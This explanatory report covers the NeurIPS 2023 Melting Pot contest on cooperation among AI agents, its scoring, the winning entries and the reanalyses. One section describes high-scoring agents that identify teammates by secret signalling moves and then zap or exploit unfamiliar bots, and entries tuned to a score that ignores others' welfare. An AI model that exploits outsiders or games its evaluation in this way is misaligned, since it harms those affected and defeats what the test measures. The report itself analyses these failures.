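# The NeurIPS 2023 Melting Pot Contest: What Its Results Report Found About Cooperation Among AI Agents

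## What did the contest test, and how did it keep score?

The Melting Pot Contest was an artificial intelligence competition held in the autumn of 2023 as part of NeurIPS, one of the main annual conferences on machine learning. Teams built groups of software agents for four simulated game worlds. The organizers then placed those agents among players they had not encountered before and measured how much reward the agents collected. All four worlds are mixed-motive games, in which everyone can gain by cooperating but each player has an incentive not to. The usual example is a shared fishery, where every boat does better if the others hold back.

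Researchers from the Cooperative AI Foundation (a charity registered in England and Wales), Google DeepMind and MIT organized the contest. The foundation and Google DeepMind also sponsored it, and AIcrowd, a company that hosts such competitions, ran the submissions on its servers. AIcrowd's contest page lists prizes of $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000, plus up to $50,000 in computing credits and $10,000 in travel grants to widen participation.

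A year later, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) published the results in *Melting Pot Contest*. They had wanted to measure what they call cooperative intelligence. Under their working definition, an agent has it to the extent that it can reach its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", across many environments and with many kinds of partner. They wanted progress on cooperation in particular, ahead of general ability, because many social skills can be used to help or harm others. For example, the skills that let an agent make a credible promise of peace also let it make a credible threat.

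The organizers mainly hoped for entries that used multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared world, each guided by rewards. But under AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules*, teams could design agents however they liked, as long as the agents did not connect to outside resources during the test.

### The test suite

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) introduced Melting Pot as a suite of tests for MARL, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022) expanded it to more than 50 game worlds and 250 tests. The suite addresses the concern that agents that train together adapt to one another's habits, so they can look skilled in training but perform badly with different agents.

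Each test therefore keeps the world fixed and changes the players. The world, including its map, objects and rules, is called the substrate. A team's agents are the focal population, and the organizers' pre-built bots are the background population. A scenario combines a substrate, a background population and a fixed number of players from each side. Teams could train in the substrates as much as they liked, so a poor score in a scenario suggests that their agents struggled more with the other players than with the substrate.

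In *Melting Pot Contest*, the conference notice for the contest, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues gave four reasons for using the suite: it includes mixed motives, unseen partners, several environments and large groups of players. They chose four of its substrates that they judged diverse and solvable, and that require different kinds of cooperation for the group to do well.

### The four games

All four are flat grid worlds. An agent sees only a window of 11 by 11 tiles, mostly in front of it. It cannot send messages, so it can signal only through its actions.

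**Clean Up** has seven players, an orchard and a river. A player earns 1 point for each apple it collects. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate, which slows apple growth and, past a certain level, stops it. Players can clean the river only at close range, so a player has to leave the orchard to clean and earns nothing while it does. Each player therefore earns more if others do the cleaning. Apples grow fastest when two players clean at the same time. Players can also fire a beam that removes whoever it hits for 50 time steps, which they can use to punish or rob each other. The game is hard for learning agents. In trials by Agapiou and colleagues, only agents that trained on a shared reward learned to do significantly better than random play.

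**Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena** puts eight players on a map scattered with green resources, which stand for cooperating, and red ones, which stand for defecting. When one player hits another with an interaction beam, the game compares what the two are carrying and pays each of them according to the classic payoff matrix:

| Payoff to a player | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
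| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting scores more whatever the partner does, but two defectors get 1 point each, while two cooperators get 3 each. Players can also cooperate partially, because the game treats a player's inventory as a mixed strategy. Each player starts with one resource of each color. A player that picks up three more greens has four greens and one red, so it plays "cooperate" with weight 0.8. If it meets a player with four reds and one green, it gets 0.84 points and the other gets 3.84. Both then leave the map for 50 steps and return with fresh inventories. Players can choose whom to approach, so a player's reputation can matter if others have watched how it plays.

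**Territory: Rooms** starts nine players in separate rooms. Each has a color and claims walls by painting them. The paint dries after 25 steps, and the wall then gives its owner rewards at random intervals for as long as the claim lasts. The obvious peaceful division is for each player to keep to its own room, which takes little skill. But players also have a zapping beam. Two hits destroy a wall permanently, and two hits on a player remove it for the rest of the game and free up all its walls. An invader may gain a lot, but it leaves its own room undefended, which gives its neighbors a reason to invade too. No one can claim the walls they destroy on the way.

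**Allelopathic Harvest** is the largest game, with sixteen players and 348 berry plants, at first split evenly between red, green and blue. A berry's chance of ripening at each step is 0.000005 times the number of plants of its color on the map. That is 0.00058 with an even split and 0.00174, three times as high, if players replant the whole field in one color. The group therefore does best with a single crop, but half the players prefer red and half prefer green, and a player earns 2 points for eating a berry of its favorite color and 1 for any other. Replanting also takes time that a player could spend eating, so even players who agree on the color would each rather leave the planting to others.

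### The strangers

The bots determine what a scenario tests. A focal population that does well among generous partners may do badly among easily provoked ones, so the organizers needed bots that were reliably one or the other. Trivedi and colleagues describe three steps for building them, which follow the earlier Melting Pot papers.

A designer first specifies how a bot should behave. The bots are reinforcement-learning agents too, but they are easier to train than the entrants' agents because the designer can reward them directly for events in the game, such as cleaning a patch of river or planting a green berry. When no single reward produces the right behavior, the designer trains one neural network to pursue several goals on command and writes a short script that chooses the goal based on what happens in the game. The organizers call such a bot a puppet.

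The designers then train a puppet in the substrate. Its goal changes at random intervals, and it earns reward for following the current goal. Because the puppet will have to perform alongside focal agents that nobody has built yet, the designers include some training partners likely to behave like them. Finally, they test each candidate in 10 to 30 episodes with a mix of familiar and unfamiliar bots, and reject any that fails to do what they trained it to do.

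One puppet in Clean Up cleans only while at least two other players are cleaning, so focal agents can't rely on its work if they all stay in the orchard. A "suspicious" version requires three. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, grim reciprocators cooperate until they have suffered *k* defections, then defect in every later encounter. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* lists public scenarios with *k* set at 1, at 2, and at a mixture of values from 1 to 3. According to Agapiou and colleagues, the aggressive bots in Territory: Rooms received the ordinary reward but learned to fight while training alongside others that got a bonus for zapping.

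### Residents and visitors

The proportions matter as well. In resident mode the focal agents are the majority and a few bots join them; in visitor mode the focal agents are the minority. (The main text of the results paper misprints this and gives both modes the same inequality, with more focal agents than bots. The appendix has the correct version.)

Leibo and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car company to explain the reason for having both. The company cannot know whether its cars will be rare on the road or make up most of the traffic. The cars have to behave well in either case, and a habit that is harmless in one car may be disastrous when a thousand cars share it.

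In Clean Up, the best behavior depends heavily on the other players. In one public scenario, four focal agents share the map with three bots that never clean. The focal agents have to do all the cleaning, preferably all at once, so that enough apples grow to leave some after the bots have eaten. In another, three focal agents visit four bots that clean constantly and hardly eat. Any time the visitors spend cleaning is wasted, and they serve both the group and themselves best by eating. An agent that follows one fixed rule for good conduct will do badly in one of the two scenarios.

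The protocol also guards against a rigid division of labor. For each episode, the test software draws players independently from the team's submitted population, so a team that trained two dedicated cleaners and five dedicated eaters could end up with only eaters. Agents can still split the work, but they have to settle who does what after the episode begins.

### From rewards to a ranking

The ranking rested on the focal return, the average reward per focal agent in a scenario. In symbols:

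F = (1/m) × Σ cᵢ E[Rᵢ], summed over all players i = 1, …, N

Here N is the number of players in the scenario and m the number of focal agents among them. E[Rᵢ] is the total reward that player i can expect over an episode, given the random draws of agents and bots. The marker cᵢ is 1 for a focal agent and 0 for a bot, so the bots' rewards drop out of the sum. (The results paper stops the sum at m, another apparent slip; the original formula in Leibo and colleagues runs to N.)

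Raw returns are not comparable between games, since some games simply hand out more points. The organizers therefore rescaled each one against earlier baselines:

normalized score = (F − worst baseline) / (best baseline − worst baseline)

The worst baseline in a scenario gets 0 and the best gets 1, but a team can score above 1 or below 0.

The meaning of a normalized score depends on which agents set the 0 and the 1. Agapiou and colleagues report that the 0 is often the score of an agent that picks its actions at random, and the 1 is often the score of an "exploiter", an agent trained for a billion steps on the same scenario, with the same bots. Matching an exploiter is a demanding standard for an entrant who has never seen the bots. But in the Clean Up scenario with three freeloaders, the exploiter did no better than random play, and Agapiou and colleagues warn that normalized scores look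 artificially high in such cases. In one Territory: Rooms scenario, the random agent beat some of the trained ones, so the 0 there was set by an agent that did worse than random play. Trivedi and colleagues name the same two kinds of agent as their endpoints. The scenarios for the final test did not exist in 2022, so their endpoints presumably come from new runs.

In an invented example, four focal agents and three bots play Clean Up, and the focal agents collect 60, 50, 40 and 30 apples. The focal return is 180 / 4 = 45. If the worst baseline got 10 and the best got 60, the normalized score is (45 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.7. The bots collect 80 apples each, but these don't count toward the score.

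Now suppose a rival team's agents spend the episode zapping the bots out of the orchard. The four agents collect 75 apples each and the bots 5 each. The focal return rises to 75 and the score to 1.3, above the best baseline, but the total for all seven players falls from 420 apples to 315.

The score leaves out the bots' rewards, which is odd for a measure of cooperative intelligence. The definition of cooperative intelligence refers to promoting social welfare, which Trivedi and colleagues define as the sum of all players' rewards, including the bots'. (They mention other ways of adding up welfare and choose the plain sum for simplicity.) Yet they measure cooperative intelligence as the average focal return over a set of scenarios.

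The organizers restricted the contest to scenarios in which an agent can achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *Melting Pot Contest 2023*, made the stronger claim that agents *must* cooperate to attain a high return. If that were true, the focal return could stand in for the whole definition.

Cooperation is more or less the best strategy against grim reciprocators, because an agent that keeps defecting soon has no one left to exploit. But it is not the best strategy in every scenario where it can be rewarded. In one public scenario, a single focal agent visits seven bots that cooperate unconditionally, and Agapiou and colleagues state that defecting every time earns the highest reward. A full defector scores 5 against a full cooperator, who scores 0, for a total of 5, compared with 6 if both had cooperated. They add that the visiting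 agent cannot know in advance that the bots will never retaliate. That is true, but it can find out by defecting.

The suite's designers made focal return the main measure because it is easy to interpret, and because total reward is always zero in the suite's zero-sum games and so can't measure performance there. The second reason didn't apply to the contest, since none of its four games is zero-sum. Both Melting Pot papers also suggest tracking the background return, the average reward per bot, as a secondary measure and a hint of how trained agents might affect people, but the contest left it out of the ranking.

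In the last step, according to AIcrowd's page, a team's scenario scores were averaged within each substrate, and the four substrate averages then counted equally. A scenario therefore counted for more if its substrate had fewer scenarios. In the public set, Allelopathic Harvest had three scenarios and Clean Up had nine, so one Allelopathic Harvest scenario counted as much as three from Clean Up.

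### Three phases

The development phase opened on August 31, 2023, and 73 teams submitted agents. Teams had 22 public scenarios to work with, including the code and details of the bots. They could make two submissions a day, and each submission ran for four episodes per scenario.

The organizers also prepared 51 held-out scenarios, whose code and bots the teams could not see. These resembled the public ones but varied in, for example, the balance of focal agents and bots, or whether the bots reciprocated, followed a convention or did some of both. During a ten-day "practice generalization phase", teams could submit agents to 12 of the 51, three from each substrate, with 20 episodes per scenario. They received scores and could adjust their agents before the final test, which included the same 12 scenarios.

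For that test, each of the 23 remaining teams chose up to three of its existing submissions and could change nothing further. The organizers ran the chosen submissions on all 51 scenarios and ranked each team by its best one. Trivedi and colleagues report 80 episodes per submission, which in practice meant 80 per scenario. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a reanalysis of the contest data, reports that eight lower-scoring submissions got only 20, which Trivedi and colleagues do not mention. Those eight submissions' scores are therefore noisier, but the top-ranked submissions were not affected.

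Two of the 51 scenarios also contained mistakes, which became known when the organizers released the contest material in June 2024. According to the release notes in Google DeepMind's *Releases*, one Clean Up scenario used the "nice" variant of a bot instead of the ordinary one, and two of the Territory: Rooms scenarios were identical. The final test therefore had 50 different scenarios, one of which counted twice.

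## How many entries beat the baselines, and how were the best ones built?

Trivedi and colleagues report that more than 600 people in over 100 teams took part in the contest. There were 73 teams in the development phase and 23 in the practice generalization phase and the final test. In each of these three phases, eight teams scored above 1.0, meaning they beat the best baselines. Trivedi and colleagues do not say whether they were the same eight each time.

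The final result matters most because teams could read the bots' code during the development phase, and four episodes per scenario leave a lot to luck.

The final score is an average across scenarios, so a team can score above 1.0 without beating the best baseline in every scenario. A few very high scores can make up for many mediocre ones. The standard is still hard, because a single baseline would average 1.0 only if it came top in every scenario. But Trivedi and colleagues write that there is plenty of room for improvement in the vast majority of scenarios.

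Tešić and colleagues fitted a regression to the episode scores of 26 final submissions. The average normalized score was about 1.2, and the standard deviation between submissions was about 0.33. Their average counts all scenarios equally, while the contest gave equal weight to the four games. They also found no trend in scores from the first episode to the last.

### How firm is the ranking?

Trivedi and colleagues found that the 95% confidence intervals for the top 12 teams' scores overlapped very little. Each team was scored over 80 episodes per scenario, so most of the ranking is unlikely to be due to luck.

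A few extreme episodes can still strongly affect an average, so the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* repeats the ranking with the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the episodes and averages the middle half. The teams stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them became much smaller. A good part of the leaders' margin therefore came from extreme episodes, whether their own very good ones or their rivals' very bad ones.

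Both checks address chance variation between episodes, but not the choice of games. With only four games, a different selection might have changed the ranking. One of the top-ranked teams failed badly in one game because of a programming error.

### Who won?

The winning entry used hand-written rules (a hard-coded policy), even though the contest's conference notice had invited "multi-agent reinforcement learning solutions". Most submissions did use learning and started from the organizers' code, in which each agent learns independently.

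Marlshmallows almost certainly won the contest. Trivedi and colleagues don't name the winning team, but their description of its entry matches the appendix's description of Marlshmallows. Both describe an entry that had a separate policy for each game, distinguished teammates from bots, avoided places where opponents could zap it, and used breadth-first search to find paths. The only other rule-based entry in the appendix, monkey_king, used a different search method, and its description doesn't mention avoiding zaps.

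Team rookie, three students at Xiamen University, took second place with a learning entry, according to their own paper, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration* (Qin, Deng and Deng, 2024). The other ranks are less clear. The contest report's appendix is introduced as covering the top six teams but describes five: Marlshmallows, rookie, Tess-v1, monkey_king and MeltingTeam. The program for the contest session at NeurIPS lists talks by these five and three more (Maybe_This_Time, Nerozud and PPSP), without ranks.

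### Rules written by hand

The Marlshmallows policy for Clean Up shows how much a few rules can do. The agents first walk to the west wall and line up, which also lets them identify their teammates. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others in the line become harvesters, who never clean. A cleaner leaves for the orchard if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps, or if it has recently seen enough other players in the water (two for the first cleaner, three for the second). It goes back to cleaning once it has seen no apples for three steps while standing on grass. Agents that don't reach the wall in time become extra cleaners.

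These thresholds let the same policy cope with very different bots. The two cleaners keep working if they see nobody else in the river, as happens among freeloaders, and go off to eat if the river is crowded, as happens among bots that clean constantly. The agents learn nothing during the game, but they can still adjust to the other players because the programmers anticipated both cases.

In Territory: Rooms, the policy is much more aggressive. Agents claim the walls they can reach, and from step 70 they break through walls to take more. They plan routes with breadth-first search, which checks tiles in order of how many steps away they are, so the first route it finds is a shortest one. The search treats any tile that a bot could zap as an obstacle. The agents also note when a bot last fired, attack before it can fire again, and retreat while they are injured or waiting for their own beam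 to recharge.

Team monkey_king put more work into reading the screen. To speed up training, the organizers' starter kit shrank each agent's view from 88 by 88 pixels to 11 by 11, or one pixel per tile, and the organizers found no significant loss in performance. But monkey_king kept the full image. Its program checks the color of pixels at fixed positions within each tile to identify the type of ground, whether a player is standing there, and that player's color and direction. The rules then use this information.

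Its Clean Up agents also line up, this time by the river, and by step 30 they divide the work according to how many teammates they have counted:

| Focal agents | Always clean | Clean when needed | Eat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 1 | The rest |

In Territory: Rooms, monkey_king's agents waited longer to expand than Marlshmallows' did. They spend the first 35 steps painting their own walls, then stand guard in the middle of the room until step 100. After that they take unclaimed walls next door, and from step 200 they invade the room above if most of its walls are unclaimed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they look for a path to resources using depth-first search, which follows one route as far as it goes before trying another. The appendix describes this as a way of finding the shortest path, but depth-first search guarantees that only if it goes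 through all the alternatives.

### Learning, with a lot of help

The learning entries also involved a good deal of human judgment, most clearly in team rookie's entry. Qin and colleagues first trained an image-recognition network to identify the object on each tile, using 1,000 hand-labeled game images. A second network processes the observation and passes the result to a layer with a memory of earlier steps. A final layer gives each possible action a Q value, an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes that action now.

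Training such agents as a team raises the problem of credit. If the group's reward goes up, whose action deserves it? The team added up the individual rewards and used value decomposition, a method that assumes the value of a joint action is the sum of separate contributions:

Q_tot = Σ Qᵢ(τᵢ, uᵢ), summed over agents i = 1, …, n

Here τᵢ is what agent i has seen and done, and uᵢ is the action it takes. Training adjusts all the agents' networks to reduce the squared difference between Q_tot and a target, which is the group's reward at that step plus the discounted value of the best joint action at the next step. Each agent's Q value therefore comes to reflect what its action adds for the group.

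The sum also lets agents act alone once training is over. Suppose one agent values cleaning at 0.6 and wandering at 0.1, while another values eating at 0.9 and cleaning at 0.5. The best joint action is worth 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5, and the two reach it if each picks the action it values most. However, a sum can't directly express how the value of one agent's action depends on what another does at that moment. A third cleaner in Clean Up is worth less than a second, but an agent can allow for this only through what it has seen. Qin and colleagues considered a more flexible method, QMIX, but it needs information on the state of the whole game, which would have taken a lot of computation to process here.

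Summing the rewards removes the conflict of interest between teammates during training. A shared reward had already helped in Clean Up in the earlier Melting Pot trials. Qin and colleagues report that they ranked first in that game. They also penalized agents for standing in open space, in an empty orchard or by a clean river, and trained four agents alongside one selfish bot.

In Allelopathic Harvest, rookie's agents did badly. The team planned for them to turn themselves blue, an unpopular color, so that they could recognize one another. But it had swapped the codes for red and blue in its visualization, and noticed only on the last day. The team also didn't account for which way players were facing, which limited the agents' attacks.

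Tess-v1 relied on reward shaping. The team replaced the game's reward with one that directly rewarded agents for the behavior it wanted. In Allelopathic Harvest, the team trained agents with two reward functions, one after the other.

| Event | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Eating a berry of any color | +1 | +1.25 |
| Replanting a berry as red | +1 | +1 |
| Killing a player that plants another color | +1 | +0.5 |
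| Replanting a berry as another color | −1 | −1 |
| Killing a player that plants red | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The team switched functions because the agents were zapping too much. It also changed the training mix from eight learning agents and eight random ones to four learning agents and twelve random ones. With too many learners, all the agents soon planted red, and the learners unlearned the value of zapping.

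All berries count the same in this table, whatever the player's favorite color. Tess-v1's developers failed to train two kinds of agent that could work together, so they gave the green-lovers the same policy as the red-lovers. Marlshmallows, monkey_king and MeltingTeam also told or trained their agents to plant red, though Marlshmallows submitted a second version that preferred green. In four of the five entries, then, the programmers chose the crop before the game began, although Allelopathic Harvest is supposed to test whether players with different tastes can settle on one.

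For Clean Up, Tess-v1's training program also rewarded agents that had cleaned in the last ten steps whenever any agent ate an apple. This gave agents a reason to clean where it would make apples grow, rather than just fire the cleaning beam as often as possible.

### What worked for MeltingTeam, and what didn't

MeltingTeam stayed closest to the methods of the earlier Melting Pot papers and has been the most open about its failures. It used actor-critic learning, in which one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much reward to expect. When an action leads to more reward than estimated, training makes the actor more likely to choose it again.

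Rewards in Territory: Rooms can grow by orders of magnitude as an agent improves, which disrupts the critic's estimates. The team therefore added PopArt, a method that continually rescales those estimates to a standard range. This made learning faster and more stable, but only after the team slowed the rescaling. With the original setting, agents settled into a routine of never leaving their own rooms.

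The team defined "personas" so that its agents would play with a wider variety of others. A prosocial agent earned more when the population's average reward rose, and an antisocial agent earned less. Each agent drew a persona at random at the start of each episode.

The team also trained its Territory: Rooms agents in stages. A single agent first learned to break walls and claim territory while the other eight players did nothing. Two copies of that agent then trained together alongside seven idle players, with rewards for zapping others and penalties for being zapped. A third stage, with three or four learners, helped only marginally.

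Several other ideas did not pay off:

- Letting the critic see the whole map slowed training and brought no clear improvement.
- Changing the scenario from episode to episode made training unstable, because rewards differed so much between scenarios. Normalizing them didn't solve the problem.
- Training with the organizers' own bots from the public scenarios "did not help significantly".

The last item is surprising, since the final test used bots of the same general kind. But the team had trouble implementing practice with the bots, which slowed training, so the result is weak evidence that such practice is useless.

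### Five answers to the Prisoner's Dilemma

The entries differed most in the game with the simplest payoffs:

| Entry | Approach |
|---|---|
| Marlshmallows | Collect red (defecting) resources, and green only if no red is in sight |
| monkey_king | Seek cooperation, but switch to red after repeated defections by others |
| rookie | Commit each agent to pure cooperation or pure defection whenever it enters the map, and forbid defectors to start an encounter |
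| Tess-v1 | Train with +30 for a cooperative interaction, +1 for a green resource and −1 for a red one |
| MeltingTeam | Train with 3 points for mutual cooperation and nothing for any other outcome |

MeltingTeam thought its agents should ideally cooperate with teammates and defect against everyone else, but it couldn't find a way to tell the two groups apart in time. It chose pure cooperation because this generally earned its agents more than pure defection, which makes sense when most encounters are between teammates.

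The winner's choice seems to have hurt it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When Trivedi and colleagues estimated the abilities of eight submissions, the winner came out worst in that game, despite having the highest overall score. It won the contest because of its results in the other games.

### Why did hand-written rules win?

Trivedi and colleagues give two reasons. The rules of the four games are fairly easy for a person to understand, and the programmers could watch their agents in various scenarios, spot a weakness and fix it. Teams could submit twice a day until the contest closed on November 18 (AIcrowd, 2023), which allowed about 160 rounds of official feedback, besides any tests they ran on their own computers.

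Learning teams had the same opportunity, but each round took them longer because they had to retrain their agents after changing a reward, rather than just changing a threshold from two players to three. MeltingTeam says it dropped several ideas for lack of time, including agents that would adapt to whichever berry was dominant.

Agents with hand-written rules also don't have to discover useful behavior themselves. An agent in Clean Up gets no reward for cleaning, so a learning agent may never find out that cleaning makes apples grow. MeltingTeam had to give its agents extra reward for cleaning, and Tess-v1 did much the same. Marlshmallows could write a rule telling two agents to clean.

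But rules didn't guarantee success. If rookie did come second, then monkey_king, which had detailed rules for every game, finished behind an entry that learned. The quality of the rules must have mattered a great deal, and nobody has tested how much of the winner's lead came from refining its rules and how much from other things, such as recognizing teammates.

Trivedi and colleagues suspect that trained agents might have had the advantage over hand-coded ones if the games had been more intricate or harder to understand. That is plausible, since programmers can't write rules for situations they don't understand. But intricate games are also harder to learn, and the trained agents in this contest needed hand-made rewards, strategies or training stages even for games that a person can grasp in a few minutes.

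## Did the high-scoring entries cooperate with unfamiliar players?

Many of the high-scoring entries did not cooperate with unfamiliar players, judging by the organizers' review of how the bots fared and of videos of the games. The bots were also more familiar to the entries than the term "held-out scenarios" suggests.

### How new were the other players?

Trivedi and colleagues drew the 51 held-out scenarios from the same distribution as the 22 public ones and deliberately kept the two sets similar. This is common in machine learning, but it meant that the final test mostly required agents to cope with new combinations of familiar kinds of bot. It was a much weaker test of how they would handle behavior that no team could have prepared for.

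Some of the bots may have been reused from earlier work. Trivedi and colleagues write that the contest's bots were either identical to those in the earlier Melting Pot papers or made by the same process, but they don't say which kind the held-out scenarios used.

Teams could also get about 20 rounds of feedback on 12 of the 51 scenarios during the practice phase. They couldn't see the bots, but they could still use their scores to tune their agents. AIcrowd had told teams in advance that these scenarios came from the same distribution as the final test, so they had good reason to trust the feedback. Trivedi and colleagues don't report separate final scores for the 12 practice scenarios and the other 39, which would have been an easy way to see how much the practice helped.

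The organizers suspected that the final scenarios were more like the public ones than they had expected. They concluded that several high-scoring teams had overfitted their agents, tuning them too closely to the contest's conditions and scoring.

### How the bots fared

The organizers found that among the top 12 submissions, teams with a high focal return (what their own agents earned) often had a low background return (what the bots playing alongside them earned). Every team faced the same bots in the same scenarios, so apart from chance, differences in the bots' returns were due to the teams' agents.

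A low background return can have several causes, though. Agents may attack the bots or get to the apples first, but they may also just defend their walls well against an aggressive bot, which is hardly a failure to cooperate. Trivedi and colleagues compare the two returns in charts but don't quantify the relationship. They also say only that the pattern occurs "often", so some high scorers' bots may have done fine.

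The top two teams were also uneven, excelling in a few games and doing very badly in others. A general ability to cooperate would probably have carried over between games at least to some extent, so their success looks more like the result of good tactics for particular games.

Trivedi and colleagues think the likely cause is that teams overfitted their agents' training to certain games. That can't be the whole explanation, because the winner's agents followed written rules and had no training, and if rookie came second, its poor result in Allelopathic Harvest was partly due to the mix-up over color codes.

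### How agents recognized their teammates

The scoring gave teams a reason to treat bots and teammates differently. When a focal agent takes a wall from a teammate, the team gains nothing overall, but when it takes one from a bot, the team's score goes up. Bots and teammates were hard to tell apart from the image alone. Several teams solved this by having their agents open the game with distinctive moves, so any player who didn't make them had to be a bot.

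The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes how this worked in the Marlshmallows policy for Territory: Rooms:

1. Each agent starts by turning and firing its claiming beam in a fixed sequence. If a neighbor doesn't do the same, the agent treats it as a bot.
2. An agent can typically see only four of the eight other players at the start. When two players come into each other's view for the first time, they therefore have to fire the claiming beam as a signal.
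3. An agent needs at most eight such signals, one for each other player. If it sees a player fire the claiming beam more than eight times, it classifies that player as a bot.
4. The agent goes for the nearest wall that is unclaimed or belongs to a bot. When it can reach a bot, it tries to get close enough to zap it.

Rookie's agents used a similar trick in the same game. They first painted only the middle of the wall on each of the four sides and watched which other players did the same. Then they began taking territory. In Clean Up, the line-ups by Marlshmallows and monkey_king served the same purpose.

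Trivedi and colleagues give two examples from the videos. In the first, from Territory: Rooms, two focal agents start near a single bot. One eliminates the bot, and the two then share the territory. The bot earns nothing for the rest of the episode.

The organizers call this anti-social, but they don't say what kind of bot it was. In the public scenarios, the lone visitor to a focal group was sometimes an aggressor and sometimes a bot that did nothing. Eliminating an aggressor is at least partly self-defense. The Marlshmallows rules, as the appendix describes them, make no such distinction and target any bot within reach. (Trivedi and colleagues don't name the team in the video.)

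The second example comes from a Clean Up scenario in which the bots start cleaning the river once a focal agent does. The focal agents first form lines to find out who is on their side. After getting the bots to start cleaning, they switch to eating apples all the time.

The organizers are more lenient here, writing that the outcome is not necessarily anti-social. If the bots clean well and the focal agents eat everything that grows, social welfare as the contest defined it may even be high. The bots do the work and the focal agents get the food, but that imbalance doesn't lower a plain sum of rewards.

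### Was this a problem of hand-written rules?

Trivedi and colleagues found that the failure to cooperate with bots was particularly severe in hard-coded entries. They had assumed that learning agents wouldn't exploit the difference between teammates and bots, and hadn't allowed for programmers who would write rules to exploit it. But they give no figures comparing hard-coded entries with the others, and only two of the five entries in the appendix are hard-coded.

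Some of the learning entries were also designed or trained to act uncooperatively. Rookie's developers designed its method of recognizing teammates by hand, although its agents learned much of the rest of their behavior. They thought players in Territory: Rooms "should be extremely aggressive", and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they wanted agents to cooperate with one another but only weakly, or not at all, with bots. Tess-v1's training program for Territory: Rooms gave an agent 1 point for eliminating another player and 0.75 for capturing a wall.

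Some learning entries may have treated the bots better only because they couldn't tell which players were bots, as with MeltingTeam's entry in the Prisoner's Dilemma. That would explain the organizers' finding even if learning doesn't make agents more cooperative with unfamiliar players.

### Capability profiles

The organizers also tried to identify the abilities behind the scores. They labeled each scenario with its demands on players and used a method called a measurement layout to estimate a capability profile for each of eight submissions. If a submission scores well where a certain demand is present, the method assigns it a high value for the matching ability.

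The score here, as in the later reanalysis by Tešić and colleagues, is still the focal return, which is based only on the rewards of the entry's own agents and excludes the bots' rewards. A high value for "reciprocity" therefore means that the agents earned a lot in scenarios with that label, not that anyone saw them return a favor.

The organizers' model has eight abilities, one for each of the four games and one each for playing as residents, playing as visitors, defense and flexibility. It compares each ability with the matching demand, converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies the results. A serious weakness in one ability therefore lowers the prediction, even if the other abilities are strong.

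The winner was strong as a visitor, in defense and in flexibility, but was the worst of the eight entries in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Team_11, a low-ranked entry, was weak almost everywhere but was the best in Allelopathic Harvest.

The appendix lists team_2's ability in Clean Up as only 1.28, while the highest value, for team_4, is 2.22. Yet rookie reports coming second overall and first in Clean Up. Either team_2 is not rookie or these ability values don't closely track how well a team did in a game.

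To check the profiles, the organizers held back a tenth of the data and predicted the scores in it. They compared the profiles with two alternatives: always guessing the entry's own average, and XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees and predicts well but yields no profile. These are the mean squared errors, where lower is better:

| Method | Average as printed | Average of the eight rows |
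|---|---|---|
| Entry's own average score | 0.042 | 0.055 |
| Capability profile | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| XGBoost | 0.012 | 0.013 |

The printed average error for the simplest method doesn't match the rows it summarizes. The correct average makes the profiles look better, because they roughly halve the error. Much of that gain comes from team_11, for which the error fell from 0.120 to 0.012. Without team_11, the average error is 0.046 for the simplest method and 0.028 for the profiles, and for one other team the profile did no better than the simplest method. The check was also small. It used a tenth of each entry's 51 scenarios, or about five, and the organizers repeated it three times.

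### The 2025 reanalysis

Tešić and colleagues reanalyzed the contest data, focusing more narrowly on cooperative abilities. They averaged scores over blocks of five episodes, which gave 816 data points for most entries.

They started from the organizers' 16 labels. "Time pressure", "partner choice" and "ostracism" applied to exactly the same scenarios, as did "teaching" and "sanctioning", so removing duplicates left 13. They then kept only the labels that went with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. Seven remained: visitor, reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, convention following, time pressure and prosocial newcomers.

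For each entry, the model estimates seven abilities and a "base chance", the probability of success when a demand is absent. In symbols:

λᵢⱼ = θⱼ if scenario i has demand j, and ρ if it does not

Λᵢ = λᵢ₁ × λᵢ₂ × … × λᵢ₇

Here θⱼ is the entry's ability to meet demand j, ρ is its base chance, and Λᵢ is its expected score in scenario i, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The model multiplies seven factors, so a small difference in base chance can greatly change the expected score. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, the expected score is the base chance to the seventh power. The winning submission, team_1_id_3, has a base chance of 0.837, which gives an expected score of about 0.29. A lower-ranked submission, team_10_id_23, has a base chance of 0.760, which gives about 0.15, roughly half the winner's score.

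The winner also makes an interesting comparison with team_4_id_17:

| Estimate | team_1_id_3 | team_4_id_17 |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Visitor | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| Reciprocity | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Expected score with no demand | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Expected score with only the visitor demand | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Expected score with only the reciprocity demand | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The last three rows come from putting the average estimates into the formula. The winner is ahead where the label lists no requirement and further ahead as a visitor, but it falls behind where the label lists reciprocity as a requirement.

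Across entries, higher scores only sometimes went with stronger cooperative abilities. Tešić and colleagues found that several low-scoring entries had higher values for reciprocity, convention following and prosocial newcomers than some of the top scorers. Entries hardly differed in teaching, forgiveness or time pressure, but base chance was clearly higher among the high scorers.

### Did the leaders win where cooperation wasn't needed?

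Tešić and colleagues infer from the pattern in base chance that at least one top team "may have optimised for conditions where cooperation was not necessary". They think this could also be true of some learning entries, since several had a base chance about as high as the winner's.

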